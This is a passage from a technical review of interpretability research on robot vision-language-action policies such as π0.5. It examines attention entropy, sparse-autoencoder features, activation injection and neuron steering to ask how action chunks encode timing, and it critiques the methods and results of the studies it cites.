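Wang and colleagues also tried random horizons, which averaged 85.4%. They drew these uniformly from 1 to 50, so the robot executed about 25 actions per query. AutoHorizon's horizons were generally shorter, averaging between 14 and 15 actions on the long tasks. The random version may have done worse only because it replanned less often. Running AutoHorizon's own horizons in shuffled order would show whether the timing of long and short horizons matters.

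Other groups found less benefit from AutoHorizon. In the RoboTwin comparison by Xu and colleagues, it reached 57.6%, below the 61.6% of a fixed horizon of 10, but it beat every fixed horizon on the physical robot. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rule based on a different signal, reports 47.3% for AutoHorizon and 47.2% for a fixed horizon on a version of LIBERO with displaced objects. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, AutoHorizon scored 49.2% and a fixed horizon of 25 scored 51.8%.

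### Conflicting accounts of the same model

Wang and colleagues report that all the actions in a π0.5 chunk attend to the same image and instruction tokens with nearly identical weights. They infer that late actions depend on an outdated view. Xu and colleagues examine the same arrangement of tokens in the same denoising pass, but report that attention changes markedly along the chunk. They object that AutoHorizon measures the sequence's internal consistency and misses what they consider the root cause of drift, the increasingly stale observation.

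A single token might account for part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues found unusually high attention on the first instruction token in every layer. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the text part of π0.5's input as opening with a start-of-text marker, so this token may have no instruction content of its own. Suppose attention to it falls from 50% at offset 0 to 9% at offset 40, and the rest is spread evenly at both offsets. Entropy then rises from 60% of the maximum to 95%, but a comparison of the image patches would show no change, because their weights relative to one another stay the same. Recomputing the entropy without this token would test this explanation. The two groups may also have examined versions of π0.5 trained on different tasks.

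### What broad attention could mean

Xu and colleagues interpret high entropy as weak grounding, meaning the late actions depend little on anything specific in the current image. At least two other explanations would fit their measurements about as well.

A late action token may instead rely on other action tokens. Xu and colleagues drop the action columns before rescaling, so the entropy doesn't show how much attention goes to action tokens. A token with 90% of its attention on the image and instruction can have the same entropy as one with 10% on them. A token that relies on other actions can still be well grounded, because token 5 can get the bowl's position from the image in one layer and token 30 can get it from token 5 in the next.

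Broad attention may also reflect several possible futures. In one LIBERO task, the robot must put two moka pots on a stove and may start with either. Ben-Ami and colleagues point out that chunks sampled from the same observation may differ a lot even though each follows a definite plan. A late action token might attend to the surroundings of both pots because both matter. This would also produce the link between broad attention and error, since a sensible chunk that reaches for the left pot has a high error when compared with a demonstration that reaches for the right one.

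Under any of these explanations, entropy cannot reflect changes in the scene since the query, because the network receives only the image taken at that time.

### Weights and the information they move

A large attention weight can have little effect if the vector it multiplies is small. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of size 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.2 from a weight of 0.1 on a vector of size 2. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) describes two more complications in π0.5. Moving a token to another position changes the weights even if its content doesn't change, so some of the attention to the ends of the chunk could come from position alone. Each layer also multiplies the result of attention by a gate that varies with the denoising step.

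In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) summed the vectors that each of the other tokens contributes to an action token across layers and heads, then compared the sizes of the sums. In π0.5, instruction tokens supplied 26% to 28% of the total on LIBERO. They combined the results for all action tokens, but the formula gives a separate value for each one, so it could also show how the shares change with offset.

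Even a share of this kind doesn't show how much the policy needs an input. An input that contributes about a quarter can be dispensable on one set of tasks and essential on another. When Shi and colleagues blocked all attention from π0.5's action tokens to the instruction, success stayed within 1.5 points of normal on three LIBERO suites but fell from 93.5% to 39.0% on the long tasks. Blocking attention to the image reduced success to between 0% and 4% on all four suites.

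Researchers had already met the same problem in language processing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. That year, Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often had little effect, and that removing lightly attended ones sometimes did great damage.

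### Testing the effect at each offset

Xu and colleagues changed how many actions the robot executed but did not intervene on attention. This tests whether entropy is a useful signal for when to stop, but does not explain why entropy rises.

Wang and colleagues masked all attention to the instruction in π0.5. With 10-action chunks, success on each LIBERO suite changed by at most 1.4 points. With 50-action chunks, compared with their main results for the same horizons, success fell from 92.7% to 81.7% on the goal suite and from 91.2% to 79.6% on the long tasks. These larger drops are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that attention to the instruction is largely redundant. Like Shi and colleagues, they masked attention for every action token at once and measured only task success, so neither experiment can show whether early or late actions needed the blocked information.

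A test of timing would examine each offset separately. A researcher could start by moving the bowl in the image, generating a new chunk from the same initial noise and measuring how much each action changes. If the action at offset 40 barely changes, it is weakly grounded in the image. If it does change, the researcher could then block attention from token 40 alone, in all layers and denoising passes, first to the image and then to the other action tokens. A response that disappears only in the second case must have come through the other actions. If the explanation based on several futures is right, removing one of the two moka pots should lower the entropy at late offsets.

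Two papers have run parts of this test. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) blurs random regions of the image and measures how far the predicted action moves. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) masks the target object and measures the change in the action activations at each layer of π0.5. The change grows up to the middle layers and shrinks in the late ones. Either measurement could be made separately for each offset in the chunk.

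According to *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), blocking attention shows how much performance suffers without a path, but not whether the model normally uses that path. A researcher can test this by patching, which here means running the policy on two images that differ only in where the bowl is, and copying the attention output of token 40 from the first run into the second. If the action at offset 40 shifts towards the bowl's position in the first image, that output carried information about the position. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) used altered instructions to estimate effects of this kind for each layer and token in π0.5's action expert. It scored them by the change in the model's overall denoising error, so a study of timing would need to score each of the 50 actions separately.

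## What sparse features show about timing

After training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researcher has to work out what each feature tracks and at which timestep. Whether a feature can have a time offset depends on whether the researcher trained the SAE on each action token separately or on the average of them all.

### One code per token or one per chunk

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs. For π0.5's action expert, the training data for one SAE came from about 10,000 runs of the network with 50 action tokens each, or 500,000 activations. The SAE converts the activation $x_{t,h}$ of token $h$ at query time $t$ into a code $z_{t,h}$, a long list of feature strengths, and then rebuilds the activation from the code:

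$$z_{t,h} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x_{t,h}-b)\big), \qquad \hat x_{t,h} = W^{\top} z_{t,h} + b.$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix with one row per feature and $b$ is a learned vector. TopK keeps the 64 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The code has four or eight times as many entries as the activation. The training loss includes the usual reconstruction error and a term that encourages the use of otherwise unused features.

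The SAE is not given $h$, and all 50 tokens share one set of features. But the researcher knows which token produced each code, so the codes from one query form a table with 50 rows. Each feature's column shows the offsets at which the feature is active.

The pooled version averages the tokens first and computes a single code for the chunk:

$$\bar x_t = \tfrac{1}{50}\sum_h x_{t,h}, \qquad \bar z_t = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(\bar x_t-b)\big).$$

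If a direction has strength 5 on token 30 and 0 on the other 49, its average strength is 0.1. The average would be the same if the activity were on token 5 instead, so the pooled code doesn't show which token was active. At such a low strength, the feature may also fall outside the top 64 and disappear from the code.

Even with a per-token SAE, later steps in the analysis can discard the offset. To decide which features belong to concepts such as "open" or "bowl", Grant and colleagues took each feature's maximum over the 50 action tokens in every episode. This discarded the offsets in the SAE codes, so their 79 named concepts have none.

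### Replacing activations with pooled codes

Grant and colleagues then ran each policy with one layer's activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. In the pooled version, every action token received the same reconstructed vector. The table shows task success, averaged over layers and LIBERO suites.

| Model | Unmodified policy | One code per token | One pooled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
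| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action layers | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

They conclude that π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT encode the phase of the movement in the differences between action tokens, while the action tokens of the other three models are nearly alike. π0.5 also collapses with the pooled SAE when 32 or 128 features are active instead of 64. Over 16 combinations of suite, layer and sparsity, its success rate was 65.4% with the per-token SAE and 2.7% with the pooled one. On the long tasks, it succeeded in 1,748 of 2,500 episodes with the per-token SAE and in nine with the pooled one.

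The collapse shows that π0.5 needs differences between its action tokens, but those differences need not concern timing. Each action starts from its own random noise, which the network has to remove. If a pooled reconstruction replaces the final-layer activations in all ten denoising passes, the output stage returns the same correction for every action, and the finished chunk is

$$a_{t+h|t} = \varepsilon_h + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{p=1}^{10} v_p,$$

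where $\varepsilon_h$ is the starting noise of action $h$ and $v_p$ is the shared correction in pass $p$. The 50 actions then differ only in their leftover noise. The arm would shake even if the correct plan were to repeat one action 50 times. Pooling at an earlier layer should have a similar effect, because the later layers have little left to tell the tokens apart. Grant and colleagues describe the same leftover noise in their injection experiments, but don't apply the point to pooling.

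Starting noise can't explain OpenVLA-OFT's collapse, because the model has none. Pooling merges the seven tokens of each action as well as the eight offsets, so the action head receives seven identical vectors, an input unlike any in its training. That alone might make the policy fail.

Pooling can also be destructive when tokens have no time offsets. Grant and colleagues ran the same comparison on the vision-language model inside π0.5, whose tokens stand for image patches and words. Pooled reconstructions reduced success to 0% at layers 0 to 12 and to 5% at layer 13, but left it at 60% to 85% in the last four layers. In X-VLA's language layers, where the positions that mattered were words, an edit that restores a missing instruction worked in 54 of 90 episodes when applied through a per-token SAE and in 2 of 90 through a pooled one.

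SmolVLA's tie is hard to compare with the other results. Because of how its code is organised, Grant and colleagues replaced only the output of each layer's feed-forward block. Every token kept the vector it carries from layer to layer, so pooling removed much less than it did in π0.5.

### What writing back a residual changes

A researcher can put an SAE's output back into the network in two ways. The table above comes from replacement, which discards the original activation. A residual write-back keeps the original and adds only the change that an edit makes to the reconstruction. With a pooled SAE, this gives

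$$x'_{t,h} = x_{t,h} + (\hat r'_t - \hat r_t),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the pooled reconstruction before the edit and $\hat r'_t$ the one after it. Every token receives the same addition, so the difference between token 30 and token 10 stays exactly as it was.

Grant and colleagues compared the two methods in one setting for each of three models. With a residual write-back, pooled success rose from 0.0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100.0% on X-VLA. They don't report this comparison for π0.5.

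The recovery came from the original activations, which stayed in place and supplied the information about individual actions. The pooled code still has one value per feature for the whole chunk, so the recovery isn't evidence that it preserved timing. If the edit is zero, the added term vanishes and the policy runs normally, whatever the SAE has lost. The check does show that overwriting the tokens caused the collapse. A pooled feature can therefore still be useful for shifting a whole chunk, but it can't be used to tell which action the shift concerns.

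Pooling destroys timing information in the code by construction. Rollout success under replacement is a poor measure of how much timing information a particular policy contains, because noise, joint dimensions and image positions can also make tokens differ.

The same check casts doubt on the results for GR00T and X-VLA. It puts their success with pooled replacement at 2.0% and 3.3%, whereas the main comparison reports averages of 82.6% and 80.4%. Grant and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The low figures may come from unusually sensitive layers, but GR00T can't have many of those, because its average is so close to the unmodified policy's. Both models also generate actions by flow matching, so their success should collapse under pooling if the noise argument is right. We would not rely on the finding that these two models tolerate pooling until someone resolves the discrepancy.

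### A loss that made successive codes nearly identical

Grant and colleagues also tested an SAE that was meant to produce smoother features. They borrowed the method from work on language models, where it encourages neighbouring words to have similar codes. Leaving out a mirrored second term, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{rec}} - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{e^{s(z^i_t,\,z^i_{t-1})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z^i_t,\,z^j_{t-1})}},$$

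where $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ is the usual reconstruction error, $s$ is cosine similarity and $i$ and $j$ run over a batch of $N$ examples. The added term rewards a code for resembling its own predecessor more than it resembles the predecessors of other codes. They set its weight $\alpha$ to 1 and did not try other values.

In a diagnostic at layer 8, the average similarity between successive codes rose from 0.857 to 0.997. Task success fell on all five models:

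| Model | Reconstruction error, ordinary | Reconstruction error, with added term | Success, ordinary | Success, with added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 81.3% | 71.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.072 | 0.342 | 80.1% | 46.2% |
| SmolVLA | 0.002 | 0.108 | 67.2% | 35.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 80.0% | 76.2% |
| X-VLA | 0.008 | 0.015 | 50.6% | 23.5% |

Grant and colleagues attribute the losses to codes that no longer distinguish phases of the task. That explanation may hold for π0.5 and X-VLA, where reconstruction stayed accurate. On SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, reconstruction became much worse, which could account for the drop. The similarity between OpenVLA-OFT's codes also reached only 0.717, so they never became nearly identical. GR00T gives the cleanest comparison because its reconstruction was slightly better, yet its success was 3.8 points lower.

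In this experiment, "successive" refers to episode time. The loss encourages token 30 at one recorded moment to be similar to token 30 at the next, but it does not compare tokens 30 and 31 of the same chunk. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy needs its features to change during an episode, and it provides no evidence about offsets. A loss that encouraged features to follow a particular future moment would pair token $h$ at time $t$ with token $h-1$ at time $t+1$, because both concern the action at $t+h$.

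Pooled codes changed over episode time about as much as per-token codes did, with a similarity of 0.852 between successive codes. So pooling removes the offset, but the phase of the task can still be readable from one query to the next.

In a further experiment on GR00T, Grant and colleagues suppressed features during different parts of each episode, under conditions where the unmodified policy always succeeded. Suppressing them throughout the episode reduced success to 69.5%, and suppressing them only in the early part reduced it to 70.3%. Suppressing them only in the middle or late part reduced it to about 86%. The features mattered most while the robot was starting its movement, but the experiment altered whole queries, so it cannot show which actions in a chunk depended on them.

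### Memorised, reactive and predictive features

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) used SAEs to look for features that encode information about the future. They compared three VLAs with four world-action models, which learn to predict future observations as well as actions. Cosmos Policy predicts both together. LingBot-VA first predicts the future scene and then derives actions from it. FastWAM and VLA-JEPA predict the future only during training.

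Mai and colleagues sorted features into three kinds. A memorised feature is active in only a few episodes or layouts, a reactive one responds to the present situation across many episodes, and a predictive one gives evidence about a later state or action. They introduced three scores to help tell the three kinds apart.

The first, the future consistency score, measures whether a feature's direction $d_j$ resembles a later internal state $y_{t+\delta}$:

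$$\mathrm{FCS}_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A_j|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal A_j}\ \max_{1\le\delta\le H_f}\cos(d_j,\,y_{t+\delta}),$$

where $\mathcal A_j$ is the set of moments at which feature $j$ is active and $H_f$ is the furthest step considered. Taking the maximum discards the step that produced it, as two invented features show:

| | Match 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead | 3 steps ahead | Maximum | Average |
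|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Feature Q | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

P resembles the next state and Q resembles the state three steps away, but their scores are equal. The appendix of the same paper defines the score differently, as the average of separate values computed for each $\delta$. P and Q still have equal scores under this definition, but a plot of the separate values against $\delta$ would distinguish them.

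Horizon stability is the probability that a feature active now will also be active $\delta$ steps later, averaged over $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{HS}_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{\delta=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_t s_{t,j}\,s_{t+\delta,j}}{\sum_t s_{t,j}},$$

with $s_{t,j}=1$ when feature $j$ is active at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. In this formula $H$ is the number of later steps compared. A feature that stays on throughout a long grasp scores high without referring to any particular future moment.

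Action predictiveness measures how well a feature's strength $f_j$ predicts the next $H_a$ actions with a linear fit:

$$\mathrm{AP}_j = R^2\big(a_{t+1:t+H_a} \leftarrow f_j(x_t)\big).$$

This single $R^2$ is an average of the values for the individual actions, weighted by how much each action varies. A score of 0.3 over three equally variable actions could mean 0.3 for each, or 0.9 for one and zero for the other two. Smooth robot motion also raises the score of a feature that encodes only the present action.

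Mai and colleagues inspected 45 features per model by hand, 315 in total, and labelled 18 as predictive, none of them from a direct VLA. They then trained a classifier on the three scores and four simpler statistics and applied it to all the active features. The table gives the percentage of active features that the classifier labelled predictive.

| Policy | How it uses the future | Current-image features | Imagined-future features | Action features |
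|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Imagines first, then acts | 17.0% | 53.2% | 4.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | Predicts future and actions together | 2.7% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | In training only | 13.2% | 16.9% | 59.8% |
| FastWAM | In training only | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| π0 | None | 0.8% | – | 0.5% |
| π0.5 | None | 1.2% | – | 0.8% |
| X-VLA | None | 0.3% | – | 0.9% |

LingBot-VA has the clearest predictive features, and they are in the part of the network trained to predict the future. Between 80% and 85% of Cosmos Policy's features are memorised. VLA-JEPA's high figure for action features is based on only 92 active ones.

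π0.5 has to encode its later actions to output them, so the near-absence of predictive features can't mean that it encodes nothing about the future. The labels aren't designed to find that information. Mai and colleagues gave the SAE one vector per timestep for each part of the network, so a feature has no offset within the chunk, and a feature for an action late in the chunk might well be labeled reactive. They also caution that, for direct VLAs, the future consistency score only measures correlation with what happened later. They date features by episode time. In plots of sample episodes, the predictive features tend to activate before or during the change from one phase of the task to the next.

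### Features tied to events in the motion

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5 and OpenVLA in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann's team averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before training the SAE, and that a person named each feature by inspecting the episodes where it was active. Swann's team classed at most one feature in ten as general and the rest as memorised. Mai and colleagues list the statistics behind this classification: the share of episodes in which a feature appears, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it gets. These all describe episode time, and the averaging had already removed the offset.

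Ahmed and colleagues argue that the low share of general features results from the method, since their per-token SAE found many features whose names still fit in new episodes. But they also changed how features are named, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

Jin and colleagues replaced the manual search with events computed from the motion. They find the fewest points on the hand's path that can be joined by straight lines while staying close to the whole path. This gives about four to seven key moments per episode. They group these moments by appearance, robot state and progress through the task, and keep groups that occur in at least half of a task's episodes. Before scoring a feature's activity around such a moment, they subtract its average over the window, so constant activity adds nothing to the score.

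This ranking links a feature to an event but doesn't identify the event's offset, the number of steps between the latest observation and the event. If a robot executes ten actions per query, a grasp can happen at any offset from 0 to 9. A spike in the feature's activation at that query could accompany a grasp at offset 2 in one episode and at offset 9 in another.

Jin and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time to test whether dating features identifies the ones that matter. They compared features that change at events with features that are only strong near events or throughout the task, and with randomly chosen active features.

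| Success after suppressing one feature | No suppression | Changes at events | Strong near events | Strong throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5, vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |

Timing distinguished influential features from others in OpenVLA, which outputs one action per query, but not in π0.5, which outputs chunks. In π0.5, all three rankings found action-expert features whose removal stopped the robot from completing its tasks, and none found vision-language features that had much effect on their own. Jin and colleagues think the action-expert result reflects broad sensitivity rather than a link to particular events.

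Their SAEs were trained per token, so the offset was available. Replacing π0.5's action-expert activations with the SAE reconstructions left the success rate between 95.8% and 97.2%, much closer to normal than in the experiments by Grant and colleagues. How much a per-token SAE lowers the success rate evidently depends on how the SAE was trained, not just on the policy.

### Features for each step of the chunk

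The work on failure detection by Ahmed and colleagues comes closest to identifying which future timestep a feature encodes. In simulation, their version of π0.5 outputs ten actions per query. For each action, they labelled seven decisions, such as the direction of movement along an axis or the gripper command, which gives 70 concepts. For each concept, they found a feature that was precise in new object layouts.

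A feature is precise for a concept if the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature is active. To name a feature, Ahmed and colleagues also require that it be active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true, and that it fire at least 50 times. The SAE's features met these criteria for six decisions tied to a single step of the chunk, while individual neurons in the action expert met them for one.

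Some of these features may be less specific to one timestep than their labels suggest. All the action tokens share one set of features, and Ahmed and colleagues read each decision at the token that produces it. A feature meaning "the action at this token moves forward" would be active on token 3 when action 3 moves forward and on token 7 when action 7 does. It could pass the precision test for all ten steps without encoding any particular step. Neighbouring actions also tend to be similar, so a feature that is precise for step 3 will often be precise for step 4. Reporting each feature's precision at all ten steps, on every token, would show how specific it is.

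The results also depend on the denoising pass. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that 57% to 59% of the variance in the action expert's activations at the last pass copies the action being written. The network's input is almost the finished chunk by then, so a feature there may repeat a decision made in earlier passes. At the first pass, where the input is noise, none of the SAE's features qualified for a name, although individual coordinates did for four concepts per task. In the vision-language model, which runs before the action expert, some features on the last instruction token qualified for names: closing the hand, opening it and moving down, all in the next action (offset 0).

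A feature that predicts when a movement will happen may not produce that movement when strengthened. One π0.5 feature indicates when the policy will move forward along one axis, but strengthening it pushes the arm backwards. When Ahmed and colleagues held this feature at a high value in simulation, the share of forward steps fell from 36% to 6%, whereas holding random features gave 48%. Directions found by supervised probes also steered the arm the wrong way.

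The failure alarm doesn't use offsets, and its inputs are indexed by episode time. It counts a feature as active if it is active on any token, and tracks how long and how often the feature is active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames. On π0.5 it separated failing from successful episodes with an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.988 for an alarm based on the full activations. Its median warning came 10 steps after the failure had begun, compared with 25 for the other alarm, so these features mostly detect failures early rather than predict them.

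### When "gripper closes" moves from offset 30 to offset 5

The bowl example from the first section shows how to tell an event feature from an offset feature. The policy predicts 50 actions, the robot executes 25 before the next query, and the gripper closes at step 130. Suppose a per-token SAE has a feature labeled "gripper closes". It is active on token 30 when the policy is queried at step 100, and on token 5 when it is queried at step 125. Since 100 + 30 and 125 + 5 both equal 130, the activity followed the event.

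Other kinds of feature would have behaved differently:

| What the feature tracks | Query at 100 | Query at 125 | Query at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closing of the gripper | Token 30 | Token 5 | No token |
| Offset 30, whatever the action | Token 30 | Token 30 | Token 30 |
| A closing exactly 30 steps away | Token 30 | No token | No token |
| The grasp phase, steps 120 to 135 | Tokens 20–35 | Tokens 0–10 | No token |

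The query at step 100 can't distinguish between the first three rows. A pooled code would not help either, because an event feature has the same average whether it is active on token 30 or token 5.

In general, if an event happens at step $e$, an event feature is active on token

$$h^{*} = e - t,$$

where $t$ is the time of the query. Plotted against $t$, the active token moves down by one for every step that passes. For an offset feature, the line is flat.

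A fixed query schedule can make a feature tied to particular offsets look like an event feature. For example, if queries always fall on multiples of 25 and every demonstration closes the gripper near step 130, the closing always appears near offsets 30 and 5. Starting the schedule three steps later puts the queries at steps 103 and 128 and the closing near offsets 27 and 2. An event feature should move to those new offsets. The researcher could also run the policy at every step without executing the extra chunks, so that the closing passes through offsets 30, 29, 28 and so on.

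The policy may also change its prediction of when the gripper closes from one query to the next. If the second chunk puts the closing at step 128, an event feature should be active on token 3, so the researcher should compare the feature with the gripper command in the same chunk as well as with the executed motion. At the last denoising pass, the feature could again match the command only because it copies the output, so earlier passes are more informative.

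The six single-step decisions that Ahmed and colleagues name would be good candidates for this test. Suppose one is a feature for closing the gripper at offset 7, and the robot executes five actions per query, so at the next query the same closing is at offset 2. If the feature is then active on token 2, it follows the closing. If it is inactive on token 2, and active on token 7 in other chunks only when the gripper closes at that offset, it is specific to both the event and the offset.

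## What happens when activations are changed

A feature such as the progress direction in π0.5 can be easy to decode and still have no visible effect on the robot. Changing an activation tests directly for an effect. If only the action at offset 30 changes in response, the activation influences that action, whatever else it correlates with.

Every such experiment involves four choices, and a broad choice is simpler to make but hides something about timing.

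| Choice | Narrow version | Broad version | What the broad version hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | One layer | Several or all | Where in the network the effect arises |
| Token positions | One action token | All action tokens, or the image and instruction tokens | Which token was responsible |
| Queries | One query, with nothing executed | Every query in an episode | Whether the change acted directly or through the altered scene |
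| Denoising steps | One pass | All passes | When the network settled the action |

A researcher can measure the change in each of the 50 actions, in their average, in the position where the chunk ends, or in task success, but only the first gives a separate result for each offset.

### Replacing every action token

Grant and colleagues made the broad choice for token positions, queries and denoising steps. They recorded π0.5's activations while it completed one task. They then ran it in the scene of a second task, with the second task's instruction, and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones:

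$$x^{\ell}_{t,h} \leftarrow x^{\ell,\text{rec}}_{t,h}, \qquad \ell = 16, 17, \quad h = 0, \ldots, 49.$$

They did this at every query in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, while the image and instruction tokens kept their own values. They call the method activation injection.

The robot's actions were compared with those from ordinary episodes of both tasks, using cosine similarity, to decide which task it was following. π0.5 followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed the task in its instruction in 2.6%. The 99.6% figure is the same whether or not near-ties (steps where the two similarities differ by at most 0.05) count, but they make a large difference for some other models.

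| Model | Followed the recorded task, near-ties excluded | Near-ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7%, judged by the hand's velocity |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

In X-VLA, 60% of the steps were near-ties, so the 99.8% figure applies to only a minority of what the robot did. SmolVLA's figure combines 78.6% for injection into the action expert and 25.6% for injection into the vision-language model. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its layers alternate between the two. But as in their SAE experiments, they replaced only the output of SmolVLA's feed-forward blocks, which may explain part of the difference. In ACT, the output after injection was bit-for-bit identical, and they conclude that ACT provides no evidence either way. An unused decoder layer, like those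 in the original ACT code, would give this result.

### How much of the result is playback

For π0.5, the result follows almost entirely from the choice of layers. The output stage receives only the output of layer 17. Once the recorded activations are in place there, each denoising pass returns the recorded correction, whatever the camera shows and whatever the instruction requests. The finished chunk is the starting noise plus these corrections, so

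$$a^{\text{injected}} = a^{\text{recorded}} + (\varepsilon^{\text{new}} - \varepsilon^{\text{recorded}}),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the starting noise. Grant and colleagues give this formula in an appendix and confirm it. With the recorded noise, the injected run reproduced the recorded action exactly. With fresh noise, it missed by 2.18 in one draw and 3.73 in another, although the action itself had a size of only 1.03.

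The injection therefore plays back the recorded commands with noise added, and replaying a file of motor commands would have had much the same effect. This also explains why the result didn't depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. The robot followed the recorded task in all 54 trials with each of the three policies, which were fine-tuned on 168, 512 and 1,693 episodes.

When Grant and colleagues injected random directions of the same size, the robot's actions were closer to the recorded task in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. So a large disturbance alone doesn't make the robot perform the recorded task. But this control doesn't distinguish playback from a motor plan, because both would pass it.

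Because the recorded robot might already have been grasping while the live one was still approaching, another control matched the recorded steps to the live episode by the path of the hand. This gave 94.4%, against 100% for the original order and 87.0% for random order. On three other checkpoints, where the matching changed about 70% of the injected steps, it gave 67% to 69% and random order gave 70% to 72%. Since the scores stayed this high when the steps were shuffled, they provide little evidence about when anything happens. The shuffling also moved whole queries, so it did not test the order of actions within a chunk.

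Grant and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a physical UR10e arm, this time reusing the recorded noise. Without the recorded noise, the override was weak and the gripper commands were too large.

| Injected task | Task in the instruction | With injection | Without injection | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the blocks | Put the plush toy in the bowl | 26 of 26 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
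| Put the plush toy in the bowl | Stack the blocks | 18 of 26 | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failures, the arm first reached for the toy and turned to something else only after it had failed to grasp it.

They also moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded place. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded place and closed its gripper there, either on empty air or on another block. They interpret this as a motor program tied to positions in the workspace. However, with the recorded noise, the arm received the recorded commands, so it would have gone to the recorded place wherever the object was. Without injection, the same policy reached for the displaced object, which suggests that it normally does use the object's position. LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects without changing the network, gives better support for their view. They report that π0.5's success rate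 there falls from 92–98% to 8–38%.

Partial injection is more informative because the live activations still contribute. Grant and colleagues ran 35 episodes at each strength. The robot followed the recorded task in four episodes when they mixed in a quarter of the recorded activation, and in 34 when they mixed in half. They mixed at two consecutive layers, so the recorded share may have been larger than those fractions. If layer 17 mostly passes on what it receives from layer 16, the recorded activation made up about 44% of the result at quarter strength and about three quarters at half strength. The robot may have followed whichever task had the larger share, which would explain the abrupt change.

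These experiments cannot show which timestep each action token encodes. Before the last layer, any of the tokens may affect the action at offset 10, and replacing all 50 together measures only their combined effect. The result would be the same whether token 10 encoded only its own action or a few tokens encoded the plan for the whole chunk.

### Neurons for speed and height

Other researchers make smaller changes and leave most of the computation intact. The earliest of these experiments on vision-language-action models is by Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They worked with the feed-forward block of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum,

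$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the activation. They compared each $w_i$ with the model's vocabulary to find the words it matched best, selected neurons whose vectors matched words such as "fast" or "up", and set their activity to a constant.

The simulation experiments used OpenVLA on ten long tasks. Changing neurons for "fast" produced 27.7% more hand movement on average than changing neurons for "slow", with a wide spread between settings. Changing the "up" neurons in all layers moved the hand by 0.098 on average along the measured axis, compared with 0.086 for late layers only and 0.007 for early layers only. The paper calls this comparison "temporal localization", but it concerns the order of the layers, not time in the robot's motion.

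In tests on a physical UR5 arm, with ten trials per setting, steering π0-FAST with the "low" and "slow" neurons produced the lowest and slowest movements. Steering with the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference compared with no intervention, perhaps because the model already represented the demonstrations as high and fast.

Häon and colleagues name the neurons and layers they changed but no token positions, and their formula applies to every token that a layer processes. OpenVLA outputs one action per query, so it has no timesteps within a chunk to compare. π0-FAST outputs chunks, and the speed test on the UR5 was well suited to comparing them because every version of the policy started from the same point. At each step, the researchers ran all the versions on the same observation and executed only the unmodified one. They then averaged the distance between successive actions.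 Keeping the distances separate would have shown whether the "slow" neurons slowed the whole chunk or only its beginning.

COAST (Miao and colleagues, 2026) targets task success rather than a property of the motion. Grant and colleagues describe it as gating one layer towards a subspace found in successful episodes, which raises success on the instructed task in π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5. They don't specify which token positions it changes. The reported effect is on task success, which can't be divided among the offsets of a chunk.

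### One vector for every token

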